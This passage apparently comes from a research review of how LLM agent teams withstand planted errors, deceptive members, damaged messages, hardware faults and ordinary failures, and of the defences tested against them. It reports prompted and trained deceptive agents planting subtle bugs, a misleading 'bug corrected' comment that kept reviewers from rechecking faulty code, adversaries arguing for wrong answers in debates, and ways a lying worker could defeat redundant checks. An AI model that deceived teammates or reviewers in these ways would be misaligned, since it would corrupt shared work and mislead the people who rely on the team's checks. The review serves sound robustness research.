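| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% | 52.9% | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 47.5% | 17.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 39.1% | 25.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 53.1% | 11.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 53.8% | 11.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 29.9% | 34.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 22.7% | 42.0 |

(The paper prints an average of 48.4% for P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, but the six teams' scores average 39.1%, which is also the figure it gives for injected code errors elsewhere.)

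With P_e held at 0.2, the loss grows almost in proportion to the message error rate (P_m). The measured losses are 4.2 points at P_m = 0.2, 11.8 at 0.4, 17.2 at 0.6 and 25.6 at 1.0. If the loss were exactly proportional, reaching the same 25.6 points at 1.0, the first three would be 5.1, 10.2 and 15.4. The drop between 0 and 0.2 is the smallest of the first three steps, although the 2024 version describes it as the steepest part of the curve.

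Even a low rate can affect most runs. If the faulty agent sends five messages and P_m is 0.2, all five are clean with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so 67% of runs contain at least one faulty message. If a single faulty message did as much damage as five, the teams would lose 67% of 25.6 points, or about 17, but they lost only about 4. Either the teams recover from an isolated faulty message, or many faulty agents send only one or two messages per task, so fewer runs are affected.

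Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. The table only partly supports this. Raising either P_m or P_e from 0.2 to 0.4 makes 8% of the lines wrong, and the losses are nearly the same, at 11.8 and 11.7 points respectively. But raising P_m to 0.6 lowers the teams' performance by another 5.4 points, while raising P_e to 0.6 doesn't lower it further. Almost two thirds of the six teams' combined fall when P_e rose from 0.2 to 0.4 came from one team, Self-collaboration, which dropped from 68.3% to 39.0%.

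Raising P_e from 0.4 to 0.6 helped three teams. MetaGPT solved seven more problems, and Self-collaboration and MAD solved four more each. Huang and colleagues attribute this to teammates noticing that a message with so many mistakes looks wrong and asking for a correction. Gains this small could also be due to chance. But the explanation fits the results when every message was faulty, since asking for a correction helps little if the program corrupts the corrected message too. In that condition, all six teams did worse at 0.6 than at 0.4, and MetaGPT fell from 15.9% to 6.7%.

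### Errors of form and errors of meaning

The errors in the table are semantic. When Huang and colleagues injected syntactic errors instead, the six teams solved 47.8% of the problems on average, a drop of 17.0 points, compared with 25.6 points for semantic errors. Models learn from a great deal of working code, so a missing bracket is easy for them to spot, but recognizing that a loop should start at 0 instead of 1 requires understanding the task.

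The average hides large differences between the teams:

| Team | No errors | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MetaGPT | 50.0% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Self-collaboration | 76.2% | 40.9% | 75.6% |
| Camel | 62.2% | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| SPP | 65.2% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| MAD | 62.2% | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| AgentVerse | 72.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% |

Self-collaboration runs its code through an external compiler, which stops syntactic errors even if no agent notices them. Excluding this team shrinks the gap between syntactic and semantic errors from 8.6 points to 3.4. In SPP and AgentVerse, syntactic errors did more damage than semantic ones. Even an easily detected error does harm unless something in the team detects it and an agent repairs it.

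### Structures, tasks and roles

Averaged over both models and both ways of planting errors, hierarchies lost 5.5 points, groups of equals 10.5 and chains 23.7. Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top of a hierarchy, which sees several versions of an answer and can choose between them. (The published abstract gives these losses as percentages, but they are differences in points.)

The averages somewhat overstate the hierarchies' advantage. Planted errors do the most damage in code, which makes up two of the five team-and-task pairings for chains and for groups of equals but only two of eight for hierarchies, because code was the only task tested on all six teams. On code alone, with GPT-3.5 and errors in every message, chains lost about 29 points, groups of equals 32 and hierarchies 16. Most of the hierarchies' remaining advantage comes from MAD, which lost 8.5 points. AgentVerse,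 the other hierarchy, lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT, although AgentVerse started from a higher score. Each team also ran with its original designers' role descriptions, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these may account for some of the differences.

A cleaner test compared two teams of four agents, one with a leader coordinating three workers and one in which all four exchanged answers with each other. On 50 arithmetic questions, the accuracy of the team with a leader fell from 36% to 28% when errors were injected and to 30% with a deceptive agent. The accuracy of the team without a leader fell from 28% to 16% and 20%. This agrees with the main result, but the team without a leader had a larger drop by only two questions under injection and one question with a deceptive agent.

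A leader does not protect a team if information can travel only through that leader. In their later study of damaged messages, Zhou and colleagues found that both the hierarchy and the chain completed about 3% of tasks, compared with 53% for a team with an additional direct line to the decision-maker. The extra line let the evidence reach the decision-maker despite the damaged message. MAD has a similar advantage because its judge hears from two debaters working on the same problem.

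Teams lost 22.6 points on code, 9.9 on mathematics, 5.4 on judging and 4.7 on translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to rigour, because one wrong line can break a program while one poor word rarely ruins a translation. The gap between code and mathematics is smaller when the losses are measured against starting scores. Averaged over the two models, the teams solved only 42% of the mathematics questions without planted errors, so they lost almost a quarter of their starting score, compared with a little under a third for code.

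In both MetaGPT and Camel, corrupting the agent that assigns work also lowered accuracy more than corrupting the agent that does it, since an agent whose role is to follow instructions seldom questions them. Huang and colleagues then planted faults in two AgentVerse agents at once, using the arithmetic questions. With injected errors, accuracy fell from 28% to 20% when only the solver was faulty, to 14% when the critic was faulty as well, and to 12% when the second faulty agent was the planner instead. With deceptive agents, the corresponding scores were 16%, 14% and 2%. A planner and a solver that both mislead the team can evidently do more harm than two honest agents with edited messages, though this comparison rests on a difference of five questions out of 50.

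### Injection compared with covert instruction

On GPT-3.5, injection cost the teams 12.1 points and a deceptive agent 11.4, when the three structures count equally. On GPT-4o, the order was the other way round, with 11.3 points for injection and 18.2 for a deceptive agent. Broken down by task, the losses in points were:

| Task | GPT-3.5, injected | GPT-3.5, deceptive agent | GPT-4o, injected | GPT-4o, deceptive agent |
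| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Code | 25.6 | 19.9 | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| Judging | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Average of the tasks | 9.1 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 15.5 |

The small difference on GPT-3.5 changes direction when the average weights the four tasks equally instead of the three structures, so it is best read as a tie. The difference on GPT-4o keeps the same direction under both averages. It is only 1.7 points on code but much larger on translation and judging, where no test can show whether an answer is right. This pattern would fit the idea that deception is most effective where teammates cannot check the work, but the experiment cannot establish that because it did not control how many errors the deceptive agents made. GPT-4o may have followed the covert instructions more faithfully than GPT-3.5 and planted more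 errors.

On GPT-3.5, AutoTransform's deceptive agents did no more harm than AutoInject's errors, even though AutoTransform changes an agent for the whole run. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. As a conversation grew longer, the deceptive agents lost track of their instructions and began to obey teammates who asked them to correct the code. They also sometimes made no errors at all, because their errors had to be subtle. An honest agent under AutoInject may try just as hard to correct its work, but the program can add errors to the correction too.

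Tests on GPT-3.5 agents working alone support this account. Averaged over the four tasks, a lone agent's score fell by 16.3 points with injection and 26.4 with covert instruction. In teams, the two losses were almost equal, at 9.1 and 9.4 points. Teammates therefore reduced the harm from a deceptive agent more than the harm from injected errors, even though AutoInject doesn't alter a team's final message, while a lone agent's only message is its final one.

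With a third model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether a deceptive agent or injected errors did more damage depended on the team's structure. In chains, a deceptive agent lowered scores by 61.9 points and injection by 35.1. In hierarchies, the deceptive agent lowered them by 9.2 points and injection by 20.5, and in groups of equals the two were close, at 37.8 and 40.2. The result for chains would fit the explanation above, because a deceptive agent in a chain meets little opposition and so nothing prompts it to drift from its instructions, but Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation on this model.

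In one informal trial, Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by asking Camel to write the computer game Snake. With honest agents, it produced a playable version. With a deceptive assistant, the game still started, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow key sent it upwards. With injected errors, which included a missing start-up command, the game did not run at all. Injection did more damage to the game, but anyone who tried to run it would have noticed the failure.

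### Errors that helped and a comment that hid one

Injected errors sometimes raised a team's score. MAD solved 67.1% of the programming problems when syntactic errors were injected and 62.2% when none were. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an obvious error leads a teammate to request a recheck of the whole answer. In one Camel conversation, a function for Fibonacci numbers already returned the wrong value for the first number when AutoInject added another faulty line beneath it. The teammate noticed only the added line, but the rewritten function fixed both errors. The other explanation is that debaters running on the same model can get stuck repeating one another, and a strange statement may break the repetition.

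More discussion did not by itself lead to correct code. In Camel, conversations that ended in correct code averaged 9.3 rounds without injected errors and 8.9 with them, while those that ended in failure grew from 9.8 rounds to 11.6 when errors were injected.

A comment could keep agents from rechecking faulty code. Huang and colleagues gave the teams a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but that returned "false" when it did. The agents found the error when the code had no comment, but approved the code when a comment beside the faulty line said that someone had corrected the bug. Comments of this kind misled all six teams. The two versions differed only in the comment, so the example isolates its effect, but Huang and colleagues present it as a case study and do not report how often the comment worked. AutoInject's instructions for syntactic errors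 forbid such comments, but a deceptive agent could write them.

### Repair by Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two defences, called Challenger and Inspector. Challenger adds an instruction to each agent's role description that, before starting work, the agent should judge whether an incoming message comes from a saboteur. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, compares it with the conversation so far, and rewrites it if it seems to contain deliberate errors.

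The 2024 version tested each defence separately against injected errors in Self-collaboration and Camel. Both defences improved the results but did not fully restore them, and neither was consistently better than the other. The 2025 version also tested the two together. In Self-collaboration, the combination recovered about 96% of the loss from a deceptive agent and about 93% of the loss from injected errors.

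The first of these figures was slightly higher, so review did not fail against deception here. It should have been clearly lower if covert errors were inherently harder to review than injected ones. But the conditions favoured the reviewers. The prompts for both defences warn of a saboteur, so the agents knew what to look for, and an ordinary team would not. Self-collaboration also has testers and a compiler. The published abstract describes 96.4% as the most that the defences recovered.

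### Later tests on newer models

The chains are weak partly because they lack a step. In Huang and colleagues' version of MetaGPT, the tester writes a report after the engineer has finished, but no agent uses it to change the code. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this chain with newer open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, with up to 27 billion parameters. It tested the chain on HumanEval with an honest engineer and with a deceptive one, first unchanged and then with a "fixer" that rewrites the code whenever the tester reports a problem.

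McAllister and colleagues first tried AutoTransform and found its output unreliable. Some of its rewritten profiles called the agent "vicious", and models often refused to play the part. Other profiles recommended obvious errors that break a program outright, such as wrong indentation or misspelt variable names. They therefore wrote a single fixed profile, which asked for small logical errors and misleading comments. If Huang and colleagues' profiles had the same faults, their results may understate the harm that a competent deceiver can do.

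Larger models did more damage as the deceptive engineer. Without a fixer, the deceptive engineer did not lower accuracy on the smallest Qwen model, but it lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on the 9-billion-parameter model and by 53.7 points on the largest, from 97.6% to 43.9%. With a fixer, the largest Qwen model solved 97.0% of the problems despite the deceptive engineer, a loss of 0.6 points. The largest Gemma model lost 23.8 points without a fixer and 2.4 points with one. The tester and the fixer ran on the same model as the engineer, so no stronger reviewer was involved. The team was still a one-way chain, so such a chain can evidently remain accurate despite a deceptive member if a later agent can change the work.

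With models of 9 billion parameters or more, 19 planted errors survived the repair stage. The tester missed 7 of them. In one, the engineer had written "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than". The tester, which could not run the code, wrote a test with the correct result and marked it as passed, but the program actually returned something else. In 11 cases, the tester raised a problem but the fixer's version still failed. In one of these, the fixer received an accurate diagnosis and then added an unrelated speed improvement. In the last case, the tester's report happened to include the phrase for "no issues", which a simple text search counted as approval.

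McAllister and colleagues show that a team can repair deception, but they did not test random errors, so they do not show that a team repairs deception as easily as random errors. They also used short problems and an engineer that did not adapt to the tester's reports.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied the opposite case, in which nobody deceives and the wrong answers are random. Teams of 10 to 20 agents answer a question, read their neighbours' answers, revise twice, and settle the result by majority vote. In every round, each agent gives a random answer with probability p. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is the average accuracy over all rates, divided by the accuracy without errors:

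R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

In practice, they measured accuracy at p = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and joined the points with straight lines. For example, a team that scores 80%, 78%, 74%, 66%, 50% and 25% at these six rates has a resilience of 0.80. If its accuracy fell in a straight line from 80% to zero, its resilience would be 0.50. Because the formula divides by F(0), a team with low accuracy can still have high resilience. One chess team in the study had a resilience of 0.81 and an accuracy of 41%.

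More agents, more links between them and better instructions generally raised resilience. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to design the network, then had a second model rewrite each agent's instructions using cases in which neighbours had corrected or misled it. On hard mathematics problems, with ten agents and ten links, the team's resilience was 0.81. Three other methods that also improved the instructions scored 0.75 to 0.79, and one that changed only the network scored 0.49. Zhou and colleagues' network had no leader and the same number of links for every agent, unlike the star network that did best in Huang and colleagues' small test.

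As in the plurality vote described earlier, scattered wrong answers are easy to outvote. With 20 agents and p = 0.8, about 16 give random answers in the final round. If those answers are spread over ten options, each option gets fewer than two on average, so four honest agents who agree on the right answer will usually win. If the 16 instead agreed on one wrong answer, they would win by 16 votes to 4. The high scores in ResMAS therefore do not apply to falsehoods that several agents repeat.

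Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the effect of repetition more directly. They planted factual errors in questions that require combining several documents. They put the error either in a single agent's input or in shared material, where every agent that read it started from the same mistake. Across six team designs and three Qwen models, accuracy fell on average by about 2 to 4 points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when the error was shared. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate without errors but still lost between 21 and 33 points when the error was shared.

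The loss also depended on how the agents were connected. With a shared error, a fully connected team running on the 14-billion model fell from 38% to 8%, while a team with a feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%. Yu and colleagues could largely predict which arrangements would suffer most by measuring how strongly each agent passes on errors in its input and combining these measurements along the team's connections. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. None of these errors involved a deceiver, but the loss was several times larger when an error was in every agent's input than when it was in only one agent's.

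## Accidental faults in messages, hardware and ordinary runs

In the experiments above, someone introduced the wrong content deliberately, even if they placed it at random. Working teams also encounter accidental errors, such as when a network drops half a message, a memory chip flips a bit, or an agent misreads a web page. Many of these accidents are easier to notice than lies because nobody has tried to hide them, but some leave a message that still reads well, and reviewers miss those too.

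### Damaged messages

For *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026), Zhou and colleagues ran agent teams more than 29,000 times and damaged messages in transit between agents. The 100 tasks covered shopping, site administration and forum questions on simulated websites, bug fixes in real software projects, and office work in a simulated company. Each team had one of three structures and used DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models. The researchers ran each combination three times and compared the results with matching runs without damaged messages.

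Each fault occurred in the request that gives the worker its task, the observation that returns what a tool or website showed, or the handoff that passes the worker's evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. The main test covered lost requests and five kinds of handoff fault. To illustrate these, suppose the tester in the web-shop team sends the manager this message: "Order 1042: total 50 euros, delivery 0 euros, read from the order page after today's update." The right-hand column gives the share of failures that were silent in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

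| Fault | What the manager would receive | Silent failures |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lost handoff | Nothing | 0% |
| Missed deadline | The message, too late to use | 0% |
| Stale replay | Last week's message, which gives delivery as 5 euros | 10.0% |
| Altered meaning | Today's message, but with delivery as 5 euros | 26.3% |
| Missing content | "Order 1042: delivery 0 euros." | 76.2% |

The damage reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these failed. The failure rate varied moderately by kind of fault, from 73.4% for missed deadlines to 85.5% for missing content, but the share of failures that were silent varied far more. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, and missing content accounted for 69.6% of the silent ones. Of the failures that followed a lost request, 2.3% were silent. Roughly a third of all failures lacked complete records, so the true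 overall share of silent failures could be higher or lower.

A lost message is easy to detect because a timer can report that an expected message hasn't arrived. But a message with faulty content can still arrive on time and in the right format, so it passes timing and format checks. To find the fault, an agent has to know which details the message should contain or compare its contents with another source. A deceptive coder's `total > 50` can get past the tester for the same reason.

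Missing content was silent much more often than altered content. One likely reason is that a missing value, unlike a changed one, cannot contradict anything else in the conversation.

The 76.2% can include runs with correct answers, because many of the tasks also require the final answer to rest on evidence that the team actually delivered. In one forum task, three required pieces of evidence went missing, the verifier accepted the message anyway, and the run counted as a failure even though its answer was correct. Targeted falsehoods are meant to produce wrong answers, so this study's silent-failure rates are better evidence of whether reviewers notice a fault than of how far it misleads them.

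Which fault did more harm also depended on the task. In the flat structure, altered meaning caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of bug-fixing runs. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all bug-fixing runs to fail. Zhou and colleagues explain that bug fixes needed explicit evidence for the final decision. In shopping, the purchase could succeed before a later fault changed the evidence used to approve it.

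Message delays can also slow a run considerably, even when no content is lost. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* reports a test on ChatDev, a team that imitates a software company. Delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average, although the median increase was 6.6 seconds. In a simple two-agent team, the average increase was 1.3 seconds. The paper attributes the difference to knock-on effects in ChatDev's longer conversations. Some of it may be ordinary variation, because ChatDev's agents can take different numbers of turns on the same task between runs.

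### A second look or a second path

Zhou and colleagues found that teams recovered when they could still obtain the missing information. In the site-administration tasks, the worker consults a website repeatedly, so it may see the same table again after losing an observation. In 110 matched runs with DeepSeek, teams organized as chains or hierarchies lost an observation. The worker received the table later in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. It never received the table in the other 28, all of which failed. When the same teams lost the handoff instead, every run failed because browsing had already ended and no agent consulted the website again.

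A second path for the evidence also helped, which explains why the flat structure (here, a chain with an extra line from the worker to the decision-maker) completed 53.0% of its runs across all the faults, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' ranking, in which hierarchies did best, because the supervisor here receives reports from only one worker and has no other version to compare.

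The choice of faults favoured the extra line too. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the handoff, which the extra line bypasses, and the worker sent the copy on that line before the program damaged the original. The flat structure beat the other two by about 66.5 percentage points when the handoff was lost and by about 42 when it was altered. When the fault occurred before the two lines separated, the difference was less than 0.7 points. These results are good evidence for sending important information by two routes, but they don't show that a group of equals is safer than a hierarchy.

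A deceptive worker would defeat this protection by sending the same lie down both lines. Zhou and colleagues tested something similar by corrupting every path that carried the evidence. All 18 flat runs then failed, as did all 18 chain runs, with or without the study's defences.

The extra line also barely reduced silent failures. In runs with matching conditions and complete records, it cut the failure rate from about 95% in the chain to 32.1% in the flat structure, but the share of all runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Just over half of the flat structure's failures were therefore silent. Switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

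Zhou and colleagues then tried two defences. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again from the source if it isn't. Of 106 failures in the main trial, the first defence repaired 67.9% and the second repaired the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap. On forum tasks, checking the evidence raised success to 77.8%, the same rate as in clean runs, from 44.4% when content was missing and 33.3% when its meaning was altered. The second defence has to go back to the source because another copy of a damaged message contains the same damage. Against a lying worker, fetching the evidence again should help only if another agent does it.

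Final scores can hide how often a team accepts bad evidence. In one test, the flat structure completed every faulty run because the direct line kept the answers right, but in 97.2% of these runs an agent accepted evidence it should have rejected.

### Fifteen faults and what repaired them

Damaged messages are only some of the accidents that can befall a team. In *MAS-FIRE* (February 2026), Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault, which they drew from earlier studies of how agents fail. They inserted the faults in three ways:

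| Method | Fault types |
| :- | :- |
| Rewriting instructions before the run | Muddled roles, blind trust in a teammate, conflicting task instructions, vague task instructions |
| Rewriting an agent's output or history during the run | Unworkable plan, lost constraints, lost memory, over-compressed context, false statement, wrong tool, wrong value sent to a tool, malformed request to a tool |
| Rerouting messages | Message returned to its sender, message repeated many times, message sent to the wrong agents |

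For example, one fault replaces the instruction "Sort by revenue descending" with the vaguer "Organize the data appropriately". Jia and colleagues tested the faults on three teams, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote code, Camel shopped on a simulated website, and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. Table-Critic has a judge that can send a faulty answer back for criticism and revision.

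Jia and colleagues sorted the repairs by source. Some came from the team's design, such as automatic retries and revision loops, and others came from fixed rules in the software, the wording of the agents' instructions, or an agent's own reasoning. Retries and similar mechanisms responded to faulty tool requests in at least 85% of runs and corrected the fault whenever they responded. In MetaGPT, the only team on which rerouted messages could be tested, fixed rules filtered out every repeated or misdirected message, and more than 93% of the tasks the team had originally solved still succeeded.

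False statements were much harder to repair. When Jia and colleagues inserted them into MetaGPT, it solved only 45.3% of its original tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better because it more often compared a teammate's claim with the original task description, which every agent in MetaGPT can read. With DeepSeek-V3, mechanisms such as retries responded to only 5.5% of the false statements, since a well-formed sentence contains nothing to trigger them.

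Jia and colleagues report reasoning-based responses in 100% of these runs, but this figure cannot mean that the agents noticed every false statement, because the observed behaviours they list include accepting misinformation completely and acting on it.

The word "accidental" also fits these faults imperfectly, because a language model wrote the false statements to be plausible. They could be just as misleading as a deceiver's.

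The revision loop was more useful against bad plans. When given an unworkable plan, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its original successes, while MetaGPT kept 43.8% to 55.9% because its chain carried on from the faulty plan. Vague or conflicting instructions from the user hurt both teams badly. MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes, and Table-Critic kept 16.7% to 40.5%, since a critic is of limited use when the task description it checks against is wrong.

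The blind-trust fault combines an order not to check a teammate's work with errors in that work. Surprisingly, Table-Critic kept only 6.3% of its original successes under this fault with GPT-5, but 70.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 obeyed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the work anyway. A developer could easily write such an instruction with good intentions, for instance to save time, and it would let through both accidental errors and deliberate lies.

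### Flipped bits in a model

A hardware fault can change one of the billions of numbers, called weights, that store what a model has learned. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight for each faulty run. They flipped two because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit. The damaged weight stayed in place for the whole run. They tested three models as single agents, in 6,814 clean and faulty runs on 218 tasks.

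Many of the resulting errors were obvious. Sometimes the model repeated one word or fragment until it reached its output limit, and no agent recovered from this. Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool requests, completing the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of affected runs, depending on the model. They recovered either by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened or by comparing their request with the tool's required format. On smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but average output grew by half, mostly because of the repetition.

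A few faults left the model fluent and its actions valid but wrong. In the printed examples, one agent misread a number, another updated a transaction without justification, and a third reported a problem to the wrong recipient. Rubey and colleagues don't say how common such errors were, but the examples show that a random cause can produce an error that doesn't look like random noise, because the rest of the model still works and writes normal sentences around the mistake.

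A flipped bit can also make an agent easier to deceive. Rubey and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. On average, the faults made almost no difference, and for the main model the attacks succeeded in 32.7% of clean runs and 32.5% of faulty ones. The researchers then picked one fault that had let an attack through and repeated it across the whole test. With this fault, the success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. The agent did its ordinary work as well as before. Because the researchers chose this fault for its effect, its results should not be taken as typical.

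The study did not include teams, where the damage could be more widespread. Agents running on the same copy of a model share any damaged weight, so a reviewer on that copy might have the same weakness as the agent it checks.

### Failures in ordinary runs

All of these faults were injected, so one needs to know whether they resemble what goes wrong when nobody interferes. Cemri and colleagues studied more than 150 records of ordinary runs and identified 14 kinds of failure, in a classification known as MAST. They sorted these into three groups:

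- **Specification:** agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose earlier parts of the conversation, or don't know when to stop.
- **Coordination:** agents restart the conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore a teammate, or act against their own reasoning.
- **Checking:** the team stops too early, leaves out some or all of the checking, or checks incorrectly.

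No agent in these runs had instructions to deceive, but withholding a relevant fact does the same harm whatever the reason. The classification may not fully apply to teams whose agents keep separate records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

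Cemri and colleagues' labels describe how a run failed, which may be far from where it first went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the earliest error in 95 failed runs. The origins were as follows, with the nearest injected fault from the studies above:

| Origin of the failure | Share of runs | Nearest injected fault |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | Unworkable plan or wrong tool |
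| Invented fact, result or value | 26% | False statement |
| Misread or overlooked observation | 11% | Altered or incomplete observation |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8% | Altered or incomplete message |
| Fault in a tool or its connection | 7% | Malformed tool request |
| Defective task description | 4% | Vague or conflicting instructions |
| Fault in an outside system | 1% | None |

The injected faults thus cover most of the kinds that occur naturally, but in very different proportions. Handoffs and tool connections, where many of the faults are injected, account for only about 15% of the ordinary failures, while wrong decisions and fabrications account for more than two thirds. Anthropic's model Claude classified the failures, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check its classifications. In the 88 runs where people had labeled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the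 start of the failure within one step of that label 59% of the time.

Injected and natural errors also differ in whether the agent believes them. An honest agent may disown an error that a program put into its message, but an agent that makes a mistake in an ordinary failure usually believes it. In 74 of the 95 runs, the team kept the error and used it again later. A misinformed agent resembles this kind of failure more closely than an edited message does. Ordinary failures can also have several causes, and in 34 runs a second, independent fault contributed.

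Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned this evidence, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The teams therefore often failed to use evidence they already had, which would leave them open to lies as well.

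Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Teams flagged something as wrong in 29 of them and responded in some way in 34, but no response fully removed the error. These counts understate how often teams correct their errors, because a team that repaired its mistake would usually have succeeded, and its run would not have been in the sample.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected runs in the opposite way in *Aegis*. They used a language model to inject errors based on Cemri and colleagues' 14 kinds into runs that had originally succeeded, and kept 9,533 runs that then failed. They argue that the errors are realistic because the 14 kinds come from real failures. This is a fair argument about the types of error, but the sample leaves out errors that the teams overcame and tasks that were too hard for them from the start, so it can't be used to estimate how often a given mistake does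 harm. Injecting the same kind of error also does not reproduce its original cause, which can vary. Wang and colleagues found 44 runs with "incorrect verification", of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invention and 12 with something else.

Some natural failures involve no mistake by any agent. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team led by a coordinating agent, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the coordinator. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent.

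## Team members that argue for a wrong answer

A deceptive agent, unlike a program that edits messages, can defend its error in every round of a debate. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran an early test of how this affects a team. Three agents debated multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Each debate lasted three rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer. The researchers gave one agent a wrong option, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to stick to that option.

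The adversary voted for the wrong option from the start, so any change in the team's accuracy between the first and last rounds came from the other two agents. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points, depending on the subject. Three small open models lost between 9 and 25 points. GPT-4o lost about 6 points on two tests and gained 3 and 9 on the others. Its adversary ended every test with less support than it started with.

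Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the damage to persuasive skill. They tested this by having the adversary write several arguments at each step and letting another model pick the most convincing. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-3.5's loss grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points, and GPT-4o's small gain became a loss of 5 points. The selected arguments did more damage even though GPT-3.5's adversary persuaded fewer agents to choose its own option than before. The same model played both sides of each debate, so GPT-4o's small losses could mean that it argues badly for falsehoods or that it is hard to persuade. Every adversary argued, so we can't tell from this study how much an argument adds to a plain wrong answer.

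Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger teams, of up to six agents, scored higher overall, but their scores fell about as much over the rounds. Warning the honest agents about an adversary helped most models.

In *When Collaboration Fails*, published in *Scientific Reports*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) also placed a prompted adversary inside a debate. Ju and colleagues rebuilt both this attack and the 2024 attack for a common test. Without an attacker, honest agents got 68.9% of answers right. Accuracy fell to 57.8% under the rebuilt 2024 attack and to 56.4% under the rebuilt 2026 attack. Both attacks were much weaker than a deceiver Ju and colleagues had trained.

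### Random and deceptive members in the same game

Ju and colleagues (November 2026) also compared random and deceptive members in the same role in the same game, which most studies do not do. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and a fourth member start at random whole numbers between 0 and 20. In each round, every agent sees the others' positions and latest messages, writes a short message, and moves. The team succeeds if all three honest agents are on the same number within ten rounds. One honest agent has instructions to be stubborn, one to be suggestible, and one to be neutral.

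The fourth member was one of the following:

- **Random mover:** a program picks a new position at random in every round.
- **Extreme mover:** a program picks 0 or 20, whichever is farther from the honest agents' average.
- **Prompted deceiver:** a language model follows an instruction to prevent agreement while sounding cooperative.
- **Trained deceiver:** a language model has learned through training to keep the honest agents apart.

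A program picked the first two members' positions, but a language model wrote messages arguing for those positions, so these members are not pure noise. All four members argue for a position, and they differ in how they choose it and how well they argue.

The table gives the share of games that ended in agreement without a filter and with versions of three filters described earlier. W-MSR trims the highest and lowest positions, CP-WBFT hides neighbours that are less confident than the agent reading their messages, and SAC has that agent's own model score each message.

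| Filter | No disruptive member | Random mover | Extreme mover | Prompted deceiver | Trained deceiver |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 45.8% | 30.4% | 24.4% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| W-MSR | not measured | 66.1% | 36.5% | 46.9% | 23.3% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | not tested | not tested | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 13.7% |

Without a filter, the prompted deceiver did no more harm than the random mover. The extreme mover, which follows a one-line rule, did more harm than either, and the trained deceiver did by far the most.

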